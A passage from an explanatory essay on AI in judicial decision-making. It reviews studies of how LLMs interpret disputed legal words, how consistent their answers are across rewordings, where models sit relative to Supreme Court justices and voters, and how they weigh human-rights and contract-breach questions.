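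The opposing view also assumes that the law supplied an answer for GPT-4o to follow. It did in the car accident case under Wyoming's rule, but this is doubtful in the war crimes appeal. The tribunal's appeal judges had required specific direction in 2004, overturned Perišić's conviction for lack of it in 2013, and rejected the requirement in 2014. The experimenters included only one of these decisions. Following it means valuing consistency with whatever precedent is at hand, which is a respectable choice but still a value judgment. In South Dakota, treating the shared home as decisive was also a choice.

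Supporters of formalism can argue that it is fairer to defendants. The effect that looks like mercy toward Horvat looks unfair to Vuković, who had the same rank and gave the same kind of help. All seven or so judges who saw Vuković's case with the precedent supporting conviction upheld his conviction, while most of those who saw Horvat's did not. Vuković ridiculed the court, but that is not a war crime. A judge might argue that remorse has some bearing on what a defendant intended at the time, but none of the judges wrote that. Equal treatment is one of the strongest reasons for having rules, and GPT-4o treated the two defendants more equally than the judges did.

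Posner and Saran discuss further evidence for the formalist side, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge, which the law was meant to exclude. But bail in New York is unusual in having one measurable goal. Most legal standards combine several goals without specifying how much each one counts, so a model has no comparable target to optimise.

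The realist side is more persuasive in the car accident case. A judge who thinks a disfigured victim deserves full compensation can say so in public and apply the same view to every victim, likeable or not. The judges in that experiment did not favour the sympathetic party. Such departures can lead courts and legislatures to reconsider a bad rule, as happened in Kansas, whose supreme court struck down the cap in 2019. A system that applied the cap in every case would put less pressure on anyone to change it. The realist still has to explain the judges who simply got the date wrong.

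Human judges also disagree with one another, and Posner and Saran consider this a strength that a single model may be unable to copy. Disagreement among judges exposes weak arguments and gives losing parties a reason to appeal. Running GPT-5 another hundred times on the South Dakota question would produce no dissent. In his lecture, Posner said that in a close case he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". However, a litigant whose compensation depends on which judge is assigned to her may not see the variety as a benefit.

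Copying judges faithfully would create a further problem. The judges in the war crimes experiment decided partly on sympathy but wrote about precedent and policy. A model could not learn to do the same from published opinions, because they omit the sympathy. Posner and Saran suspect that this is also why models absorb an idealised picture of judging. Even if developers found another way to build a system that matched the judges' rulings in every version of the case, it would have to let character influence the outcome and then write reasons that never mentioned it. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept such a system. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they conclude that AI should support human judgment and not try to reproduce all of it.

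## Whose understanding of a disputed word does an AI system report?

Some judges see a use for LLMs in finding out what a disputed word would convey to a typical speaker, which is what a textualist wants to know. This use doesn't require a model to judge like anyone. The usual methods have known weaknesses. A judge's own sense of a word is that of one highly educated lawyer, and dictionaries list several senses from which the judge picks one. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the Biden administration's mask mandate on public transport after finding two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning things and keeping them clean. She decided that the first was more common, but only the second would cover masks. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, note that two later scholarly analyses of the word reached the opposite conclusion.

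A survey would measure common usage more directly. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a Supreme Court argument that polling a hundred ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful method. But surveys are slow and expensive, and an LLM looks like a cheap substitute. Its pretraining text includes the writing of millions of people, from novels and dissertations to celebrity gossip and comment threads. Some argue that its answer should therefore reflect common usage better than one judge's intuition or a chosen dictionary. This assumes that a model's answer about a word depends on how all those people used it. Researchers can test that assumption, but most tests came after a judge had already acted on it.

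### Landscaping and physical restraint

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, describes in detail how Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, used LLMs in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell faced a claim that he had negligently installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered liability arising from "landscaping". The court decided the case without settling what the word meant, but Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. On "a lark", he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and found that its definition matched his own view. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. Newsom proposed that judges consider LLMs as one source among several, and insisted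 that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically.

*United States v. Deleon*, a few months later, concerned a man who walked into a shop, pointed a gun at the cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone, and the court held that this robber had. Newsom again wrote separately, and asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with some device, was consistently part of the definition. According to Pruss and Allen, he concluded that the longer sentence should not have applied, because the gun had held the cashier in place only psychologically.

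In both cases Newsom was reassured that the models agreed with him. A tool that a judge trusts partly because it confirms his view is a weak check on that view. The 30 answers in *Deleon* also came from a single question. They show that the models answered it consistently, but not how they would have answered a different one, such as whether a cashier who dares not move because of a gun is physically restrained. A definition of "physically" will almost inevitably mention something physical. The case depended on whether fear of being shot is physical enough, which he didn't ask.

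Another judge soon applied the method to a question of fact instead of the meaning of a word. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a Washington, D.C., appeals court overturned a woman's conviction for leaving her dog in a hot car, for lack of evidence that the dog would come to harm. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in such heat is harmful and got a firm yes. He took this as some support for his view that the danger is common knowledge, but conceded that a chatbot is not a good proxy for common knowledge.

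### Early results in favour

Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman put real contract disputes to LLMs, often supplying the entire contract. One dispute was about a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The question was which date counts if a spouse files, withdraws the petition, and a new one follows years later. An early OpenAI model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" as the next word in its reply and 0.68% to "first". Arbel and Hoffman offered such figures as evidence for a judge to weigh, and called the method good enough for many cases that now use more expensive methods.

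Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers with an earlier survey by the law professor Kevin Tobia, which had asked roughly 2,800 English speakers whether bicycles, ambulances and other objects are vehicles. They tried several ways of putting the question to ChatGPT and settled on asking it to estimate, on a seven-point scale from almost none to almost all, how many of the survey's participants would call each object a vehicle. The estimates were close enough to the survey results that they considered the method promising.

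Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams already had the answers and adjusted their question until the model reproduced them. This criticism is fair, because a judge with a new word has no survey to compare the model's answers with and so cannot tell which wording gives an accurate one. Engel and McAdams do show that some wording can get a model to reproduce public opinion about an everyday noun.

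In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez compared language models with laypeople on disputes over ordinary meaning that courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. He concludes that leading models predict linguistic consensus as well as judges who rely on dictionaries and canons (traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts), but no better. This counts against the argument that exposure to the writing of millions gives models special insight into common usage, because such insight should have let them beat the judges. A model that only matches a judge's accuracy can still be useful as a second opinion, provided that its mistakes differ from the judge's.

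### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive published test of how models handle such questions. It used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policy covered the claim. About 30 people judged each dispute, answering yes, no or "can't decide". In one dispute, Steve's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and a minor accident breaks the GPS device in his car.

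The researchers put each dispute to the models in nine formats. The simplest asked whether the policy covers Steve, "yes or no". Another reversed the order to "no or yes", and a third asked whether he is *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he is covered, or that he isn't. The last two offered the same pair of answers as options A and B, in either order. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent reader would reach the same result all nine times.

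The researchers tested 15 models, from the small and old GPT-2 to versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4. Because Newsom's argument rests on the quantity of text used in pretraining, they chose models shaped mostly by pretraining. Several had no further training, and most of the rest had also been trained on examples of instructions being followed. For each question, the researchers recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the start of its answer.

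Some models hardly responded to the facts. With the plain yes-or-no question, three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, and six gave the same answer to at least 92% of them. The other models' answers changed a great deal with the format of the question. When the researchers asked the larger instruction-trained Llama whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, the share of disputes in which it favoured coverage shifted by 46 percentage points. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same result in every format.

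That last figure overstates the models' inconsistency, because one deviation in nine formats is enough to break unanimity. GPT-4 gave the same result in all nine formats for only five of the 138 disputes, but it did so in at least seven formats for 125 of them. Some of the formats would also confuse people, such as the one that asks whether they disagree that John is not covered. Yet even without the four formats that caused the most trouble, GPT-4's results still varied in a third of the disputes, and a lawyer who wants a particular answer needs only one format that produces it.

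Purushothama and colleagues then tested how well the gap between a model's two probabilities for each dispute predicted the share of people who thought the policy applied. They measured this with R², the proportion of the variation in the human answers that the gap accounts for, from 0 to 1. GPT-4 did best, at 0.60, with the plain yes-or-no question. The larger instruction-trained Llama reached 0.52 with the same question, and no other model got above 0.27 in any format. With a cut-off chosen to suit the human data, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time.

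One of the misses involves a sculptor, Belinda, whose home insurance covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. She fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The others may have thought that paint isn't water, or that a policy like this is not meant for artists who misuse a bath. However, the models and the people answered slightly different questions. The researchers told the models to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", but asked the people whether the policy covered the claim. A bathtub is an internal source, so GPT-4 may have given a sensible answer to the narrower question.

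These models are now old, and unlike current ones, none of them worked through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers acknowledge both limits, and also that most of the models may have seen the disputes in training, which would inflate their scores. In a follow-up, Dawson Petersen and two of the original team gave a similar task to GPT-5, which has also since been superseded. With its reasoning mode on, its answers were fairly stable when the questions were reworded, but they still did not correlate well with people's. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) similarly conclude from the results to date that the strongest models are less sensitive to phrasing and agree with people to some extent, but can still give an implausible answer when asked for a yes or no.

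Rewording is therefore becoming less of a problem, but models' answers may continue to differ from those of ordinary speakers even after rewording stops mattering. This could be harder for a court to handle. A judge who gets two answers to the same question has reason to doubt the model, but a judge who gets the same unusual answer every time has no such warning and could mistake it for common usage.

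### From an output to a legal conclusion

Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish a reliability gap from an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is a failure of consistency, and they compare current practice to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The epistemic gap is a failure to measure the right thing, which greater consistency does not fix. A survey of breakfast-cereal eaters about the temperature of the sun could be enormous and perfectly repeatable, but it would still measure only what those people believe.

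The 94.72% in the prenuptial case is the probability of a word in a particular reply to a particular question. The way a language model works does not make that figure the share of English speakers who would pick the second petition, or the chance that the couple meant the second. It might track either quantity, but showing that would require comparing many such figures with what people think. Purushothama and colleagues made this comparison and found a moderate match at best.

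There is also reason to doubt that a model's answer about "landscaping" draws mainly on how people use the word. The training text contains both ordinary use, such as gardeners writing about their work, and commentary on what words mean, such as dictionaries, textbooks and forum threads. A direct question about meaning resembles the commentary. Purushothama and colleagues think that models probably imitate or summarise it, so an answer would reflect what people have said about language more than how they use it. If so, Newsom may have consulted something closer to a blend of dictionaries than a record of ordinary speech, which would help explain why the results agreed so closely with the dictionaries.

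Grimmelmann and colleagues also think courts should now be more suspicious of fluent legal text. Readers normally take a well-argued opinion as a sign that a judge worked from the sources to the conclusion, but a model can produce the same kind of prose without that work. They leave open the possibility that the gaps will close, and draw a comparison with trademark surveys, which courts accept as evidence because the field developed standards for conducting them.

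### What the judge has already chosen

Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that a model could one day match public opinion very closely. They think the method would still mislead, because it presents a value judgment as a measurement. Before asking about a word, the judge has to decide how much context to include, and that choice can settle the case.

Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case that did not involve AI. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids firing someone "because of" sex, protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch said it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men objects to something it would accept in a woman, so sex plays a part in the decision. Justice Samuel Alito replied that hardly anyone surveyed in 1964 would have read the law that way. Both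 claimed to be applying the ordinary meaning of the text, but Gorsuch asked what the words implied, while Alito asked what readers at the time would have expected. An LLM might answer both questions correctly, but the judge would have to decide which answer was the law.

Pruss and Allen accept that if all judges put the same standard question to the same model, individual judges would differ less. But they think this would also move the choice of meaning to the people who selected the training text, rated the answers and designed the product, where litigants could no longer see it. A judge who prefers one dictionary has to cite it, and the other side can cite another, but nobody can do this with a rater's preferences. Without an agreed standard, Pruss and Allen expect judges to shop for models and prompts as they have shopped for definitions.

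They also argue that "ordinary" was never a purely factual term. Leading textualists define ordinary meaning as what a text conveys to *reasonable* people, or to a hypothetical reader, whom no one can survey. This seems right about the legal concept, but it proves less than they suggest. Tobia's survey measured how many people call a bicycle a vehicle, which is a matter of fact. The value judgment comes later, when a court decides that this number should determine whether a child may ride a bicycle in the park.

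Their last objection is about authority. A judge who let a public poll decide a case would remove her own bias from it, as would a judge who flipped a coin, but neither would be doing what the Constitution appoints judges to do. Newsom can answer that he treats the models' output as evidence and makes the decision himself. But a judge who is free to discount the evidence keeps most of the discretion that the method was supposed to limit. Publishing every question and answer, as Newsom has advocated, might preserve some limit, because others could check them, which they can't do when a judge relies on her own sense of English.

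### The proponents' replies

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) graded models' interpretations against terms that the parties to real contracts had negotiated, which answers the objection that no correct answer exists to grade them against. They hid one such term from each signed contract, typically one that settles what happens if a certain event occurs. Laypeople, experienced lawyers and LLMs read the rest of the contract and a scenario in which the missing term would matter, then predicted the missing term. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers and 88% for LLMs. The models also did well on more than a hundred further contracts of different types.

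This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can extract something true from a legal text. The models seem to have used the text, because their predictions shifted accordingly when Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, and their accuracy fell when the two researchers withheld the contract. But the experiment tested whether models could recover a hidden term that two parties had agreed on, whereas the court in *Snell* was looking for the public understanding of "landscaping", not a private intention. Even in contract law, real gaps often exist because the parties never thought about the matter, so there is no missing sentence to recover.

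Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' successes came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular contract. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. They still beat every group of humans on the unusual terms. But a party who bargained for an exception would be relying on the tool where it is least accurate, and its errors would tend to replace the exception with the standard term.

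Arbel and Hoffman respond to the objection that LLM judgments are unstable by asking what the alternative is. Their main target is a study by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who had an LLM reword each of five disputes from their earlier article 2,000 times and found the resulting judgments highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated how often rewording would change GPT-4.1's verdict. Their estimates were 3% or less for two disputes and 2–9% for a third, but 28–52% and 31–47% for the other two, which approaches a coin flip. They point out that all five disputes came from the most contested cases that reach appeal courts, but those are the cases in which a judge would want help.

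They also note that people disagree with one another. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged everyday questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and three leading models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. So asking one of these models was about as informative as asking one stranger. Supporters can reasonably say that a judge's intuition is also just one person's. But the models originally appealed because they were supposed to reflect the collective voice of everyone who has posted online, and these results fall far short of that.

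### Whose usage counts as ordinary

Ordinary speakers do not all use words the same way, and Arbel and Hoffman concede that their method could get things wrong for parties whose usage differs from the majority's. They mention a Swiss buyer and a New York seller who disagreed about whether "chicken" includes old stewing birds, and an Orthodox cantor whose Passover engagement at a Miami Beach hotel may or may not have included a second Seder, since Orthodox and Reform practice differ. In cases like these they would use a model only if the parties had agreed to it in the contract. Statutes cannot meet that condition, because a person charged under a criminal law has not agreed to any group's usage. If the law dates from 1964, a model trained mostly on recent writing may also reflect the wrong generation's usage.

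A model's training text over-represents people who write a lot online and carries their political leanings. Developers then adjust the model using ratings from workers who, as critics cited by Pruss and Allen point out, are often not native English speakers. These influences don't make an answer wrong, but the "ordinary speaker" it describes is a mix of people that no legislature chose and whose proportions the court cannot inspect.

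The mixture of understandings that an AI system reports may favour some litigants over others. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers matched the human answers fairly well overall, but they were more uniform and appeared to favour the government and corporations. Most of the differences were moderate, but even a moderate bias can matter in a dispute between a policyholder and an insurer, especially if every court consults similar models. Arbel and Hoffman accept that using models to fill gaps in consumer contracts may produce answers that benefit firms. They defend the method as cheaper than a survey and easier for consumers to contest, and add that surveys might do no better for consumers, because existing contracts shape what people expect.

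Reporting a single confident meaning also hides how divided people are, an effect that some researchers call ambiguity collapse. In law, that division can decide the case. American courts generally read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, and the rule of lenity resolves doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. Suppose 55 people in 100 would say that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping and 45 would say that it is. A model that accurately reports the majority view answers "no", and Snell loses. A court that saw the split might call the word ambiguous and make the insurer pay. People in the insurance study could choose "can't decide", but the models didn't have that option.

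Schneider and Anastasopoulos suggest a more modest use, in which a judge asks a model for arguments on both sides and examines each one critically. In *Deleon*, the model might have given arguments for and against treating a gun as a restraint. Newsom would then have had to explain in his own words why a cashier who could not safely move was not restrained.

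## Whose political and moral views do AI rulings resemble?

Legal questions about abortion, gun control and voting rights are more politically charged than the question of what counts as landscaping. Political scientists have long inferred the outlook of US Supreme Court justices from their votes, and the same method works on any system that can vote on cases. Aldahoul and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLMs as part of a comparison of 43 models with justices, members of Congress and ordinary voters.

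For the Court, they collected 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026 and told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge. Each model read a description of each case and could answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". They then combined the votes of 40 models with those of the 16 justices who served in those years. They had the justices' votes for 1,444 of the cases.

### Placing models among the justices

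Counting liberal and conservative votes would be crude, because somebody would have to label every case, and some cases reveal more about a judge's outlook than others. An ideal-point model needs no labels. It assumes that each voter has a position on a line, and it estimates those positions, along with two features of each case, from the pattern of who voted with whom. The tutorial *PSS IRT* gives the basic formula, which in full is:

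P(vote = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βθ − α)))

Here θ is the voter's position, or ideal point. Aldahoul and colleagues used the software MCMCpack, which calls the case's two features discrimination (β) and difficulty (α). Discrimination is how sharply the case separates voters along the line. Difficulty is how strong a pull a voter needs before choosing the side coded as 1. MCMCpack uses a slightly different curve, based on the normal distribution, but the idea is the same.

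Suppose 1 stands for a conservative vote, and a conservative justice sits at +1, a liberal justice at −1 and an LLM at −0.3. In a case with β = 2 and α = 0, the formula gives the conservative justice an 88% chance of voting for the conservative side, the liberal justice 12% and the LLM 35%. In a case with β = 0 and α = −3, the voter's position drops out and each has a 95% chance of voting for the same side, so the votes provide no information about anyone's outlook. The software works in reverse, using the recorded votes to estimate the positions and case features that best explain them. The votes alone can't determine which end of the line is conservative, so the researchers fixed Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side.

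Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito were at the conservative end, with John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy slightly to their left. The five justices appointed by Democrats were at the liberal end, together with David Souter and John Paul Stevens, two Republican appointees who often voted with them. Every model was to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. Those nearest the centre included GLM 5 Turbo, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The most liberal, including Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 Mini, were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, but these are very small models that a court is unlikely to use. Aldahoul and colleagues left out of the plot any model that answered "Neither", an option judges don't have, in more than half the cases.

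The order of the justices is a reason for some caution. Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch appear closer to the centre than Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote in many of the Court's closest cases until he retired in 2018. Kennedy never sat with Kavanaugh or Barrett, so the software can compare him with them only through other voters. Most of those voters are LLMs, which outnumber the justices 40 to 16, so the line may partly reflect whatever divides the models from one another. The finding that all the models are to the left of Roberts is probably more reliable than any model's exact place.

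A simpler measure shows a weaker partisan lean. Aldahoul and colleagues calculated how often each model voted the same way as the justices appointed by each party. Most models agreed with the two groups at similar rates, and the models differed less from one another than the justices did.

### What a position near the middle can hide

Part of that closeness comes from cases in which the justices agreed with each other. They were unanimous in 42% of cases in the 2024–25 term, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. In a unanimous case, a model agrees with both parties' appointees or with neither. If the Court's divided cases always split along party lines, a model that took the liberal side in 70% of them would agree with Democratic appointees 40 percentage points more often than with Republican ones. If 42% of all cases were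 unanimous and the model matched the Court in nine out of ten of those, its overall agreement would be 78% with Democratic appointees and 55% with Republican ones. The gap would shrink to 23 points even though the model's outlook had not changed.

Ideal-point models are supposed to avoid this, and by default MCMCpack's *MCMCirt1d* function drops any case in which everyone votes alike. But 40 language models will rarely all side with a unanimous Court, so many 9–0 cases probably stay in the data. Those cases show differences among the models but not among the justices.

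A model with strong views can also get a middling score. The variances that Aldahoul and colleagues report imply that the typical justice voted with most of his or her own party's appointees about 92% of the time. The typical model split about 55 to 45 between the two parties' positions. That split could reflect moderation, or firm liberal rulings on some subjects and firm conservative ones on others. It could also be close to guesswork, since a short case description often doesn't reveal which side is the liberal one.

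Survey answers are easier to interpret politically, so the researchers also gave the models 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 American voters. They scored each topic so that 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.05 on gun control and 0.70 on abortion, but −0.21 on healthcare and −0.24 on government spending. Its average over the eight topics is 0.34, close to the median voter's 0.30. The scores are rough because each topic had only a handful of questions, and nobody has shown that they carry over to rulings. If they do, the scores for individual topics matter rather than the average, because a litigant gets a ruling on a particular issue, such as guns or healthcare.

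Across all models and topics, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Memorization of past outcomes, which Zheng and colleagues ran into, is a further difficulty with newer models. When given no profile of the judge, Claude Opus 5 matched the Court's answer in 97% of divided cases, and the smaller Qwen3.7-Flash did so in 77%. A model that has memorized outcomes will resemble whichever side won. Republican appointees have held a majority on the Court for nearly all of the past two decades, so memorization could make a model look more conservative on old cases than it would be on new ones.

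In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5 and three other models to forecast every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. The models did surprisingly well on some aspects of the decisions, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. Models may also exaggerate that alignment. In a test reported in the Next Big Idea Club article, a popular model given the briefs from the 2024–25 term predicted a 6–3 result in 42% of cases, when the true figure was 15%. Although these were predictions and not rulings, they suggest that a model told to pretend to be a justice may act more partisan than the real justices.

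### Human rights in Strasbourg

American justices are unusually easy to place on a scale between the country's two main parties. No such scale exists for the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights and has judges from 46 countries. Researchers have instead compared which facts influence the court's decisions and which influence a model's.

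*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares what a court and ten models gave weight to in 1,000 cases on the right to a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. The researchers coded each case for 45 features, such as long delays or problems with access to a lawyer, and estimated how much weight the court and each model gave to each feature. They then compared each model's weights with the court's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the relative weights are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.844 and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.842. Mistral Large scored 0.083, Claude Haiku 4.5 −0.057 and GPT-5.4-nano −0.211.

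If these figures are right, some models weigh a fair-trial complaint much as the court does, while others respond to almost unrelated factors. One weakness of the comparison is that the features only partly explain the court's own decisions. Given one case with a violation and one without, a statistical model built on these features would rank the pair correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another is that the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini, the highest-scoring model, to code the features, so the comparison relies on that model's own reading of the facts, which may have raised its score.

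*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the same court, found that models lean towards finding a violation. The study describes this as a bias towards the more common outcome, which resembles GPT-4o's apparent habit of affirming in the war crimes appeal. It could also reflect a liberal tilt, or at least a preference for individuals over the state. A bias towards the common outcome would make models lean against applicants in a court where applicants usually lose, but a preference for individuals would not.

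The same study describes an error that is harder to explain by frequency. Judges in Strasbourg ask whether a restriction on a right is proportionate to its aim. In a case about a Turkish prison, the court seems to have accepted the restriction because the prison needed a workable security system. The models gave this need too little weight, much like someone who knows human rights law but has never had to think about running a prison.

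### Advice on breaking a contract

Many value judgments in private law have no obvious place on a political scale. Suppose a seller who has promised goods to one buyer gets a better offer from another. She could break the first contract, compensate the first buyer for his loss, and still make more money. Economists call this efficient breach. *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (Parisi, Porat and Bix, 2024) sets out the standard economic view that allowing a breach is good for society if the party who breaks the contract gains more than the other loses. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that a deliberate breach overrides the other party's autonomy and that money alone cannot put this right.

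Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, put this choice to five leading models of the time and collected 158,388 pieces of advice. In the baseline cases, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Google's Gemini Pro and 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.1. Rizner's summary, also titled *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, reports that all the models correctly put the point at which breach starts to pay at about $2,001. He suggests that the difference in advice may come from the values built into each system. It may also come from how each model interpreted the question, because "should I break this contract?" can be a request for financial or moral advice. A model that always treats it as financial will look like a follower of Holmes, and one that always treats it as moral will look like a follower of Shiffrin.

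The researchers then added a liquidated-damages clause, which states in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. With the clause, the models advised breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was already at 100%, so the average understates the effect on the others. The law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found that people are also more willing to break a contract with such a clause. This need not be an error, because a client can reasonably take the clause to mean that both sides had considered a breach and agreed what it would cost. However, parties also use these clauses just to avoid a later argument about the amount.

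Telling the models to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left GPT-5 unchanged. These changes would move Claude from its baseline to about 28% and Gemini to about 50%, much closer together than before. Claude may have associated lawyers with pursuing a client's interests, and Gemini may have associated them with avoiding disputes. Real lawyers do both, and the instruction did not specify which to prioritize.

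Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company, and he and Krzus published the study as a Filevine working paper. Such a company benefits if law firms believe that choosing a model takes expertise. The study also covers advice, not adjudication. American law normally awards money for a broken contract whatever the seller's motive, so a judge who favours breach and one who abhors it could order the same damages. The 96-point gap might therefore mostly disappear in court. It would be more likely to survive where a judge has discretion, for example over whether money is enough or the seller must deliver.

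The study shows that a model's position on the left-right scale is a poor guide to its other values. In the voter survey, GPT-4o was among the most liberal models, and more liberal than the average strong Democrat. GPT-5, a later model from the same company, always gave the advice that free-market economists would give.

Models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano had the highest and lowest scores on the Strasbourg decisions. In the car accident case that Posner and Saran used, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at opposite ends, with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o in between. The company may still matter, since Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's Grok models to be the most conservative on average in the voter survey. Differences between individual models look more stable than differences between companies. *When Do Language Models Endorse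 Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) asked models about trade-offs between rights and other goals, using two human rights documents and four languages, and the ranking of models by willingness to limit rights stayed much the same. A court can therefore learn something by testing the model it uses, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced that model with a new version.

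### Biased compared with what?

When Aldahoul and colleagues compared AI models with justices, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B was one of the models nearest the centre. Compared with voters, it was one of the most liberal, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The two comparisons used different questions, which explains some of the difference, but they also measured the model against different people, so whether it is biased depends on which comparison is the right one.

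Judges are the obvious baseline for a system that drafts rulings, because they have legal authority and would have to correct drafts that depart from their views. But the bench changes with each appointment. A model that matched the middle of the Supreme Court in 2010 would appear to have moved left by 2026 even if it hadn't changed, because Donald Trump's three appointments moved the Court to the right. Using judges as the baseline also hides their own biases. A model that treated the remorseful and the unrepentant war crimes defendants alike would count as biased because the judges treated them differently.

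The public is a more democratic baseline. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' views on Supreme Court cases with both public opinion and the models' training text. But constitutions protect unpopular speakers and criminal defendants because majorities often will not, so a court that always ruled with the median voter would fail at part of its job. It is also unclear which public should count. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) compares models with 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties. The political center differs between the Dutch parliament and the US Congress, but the same model may serve courts in both countries.

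Where a law clearly states its aim, that aim is the best baseline. New York's bail statute, for example, has a single goal, and people of any party could agree that a model pursuing a different one was biased. Hard cases seldom involve such a clear aim. The European Convention on Human Rights aims to protect individuals but also allows states to restrict many rights when necessary, without specifying how much loss of privacy prison security can justify. In such disputes, comparing the model with judges is probably most useful, provided that the evaluator names the judges and the period and separately reports cases where the judges disagreed.

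Some developers and researchers treat a balanced answer as the neutral one. That works for a chatbot explaining a debate, but a court has to rule for one side. Balance is also hard to recognise. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three LLMs to grade political answers, with positive scores for left-leaning answers and negative scores for right-leaning ones. In a test on three samples, the graders gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and one written to be balanced 15.5. If that last answer was in fact balanced, the graders placed the centre too far to the right, and a model trained to score zero would have to lean right. But the scores are also consistent with the graders being accurate and the writers' idea of balance leaning left.

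Consistency is easier to test because it doesn't require agreement on where the political centre is. If a model would let a city move anti-abortion protesters away from a clinic, an evaluator can change the protesters to climate activists outside an oil company's office, keep the noise and obstruction the same, and see whether the ruling changes. This tests for bias between political causes, rather than between types of litigant, such as employers and employees. A model that favoured one political party's causes would fail. But a model that always let the city remove protesters would pass, as would one that never did, even though their rulings reflect opposite views of how much protest a city should have to tolerate.

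## How does an AI system choose when values conflict?

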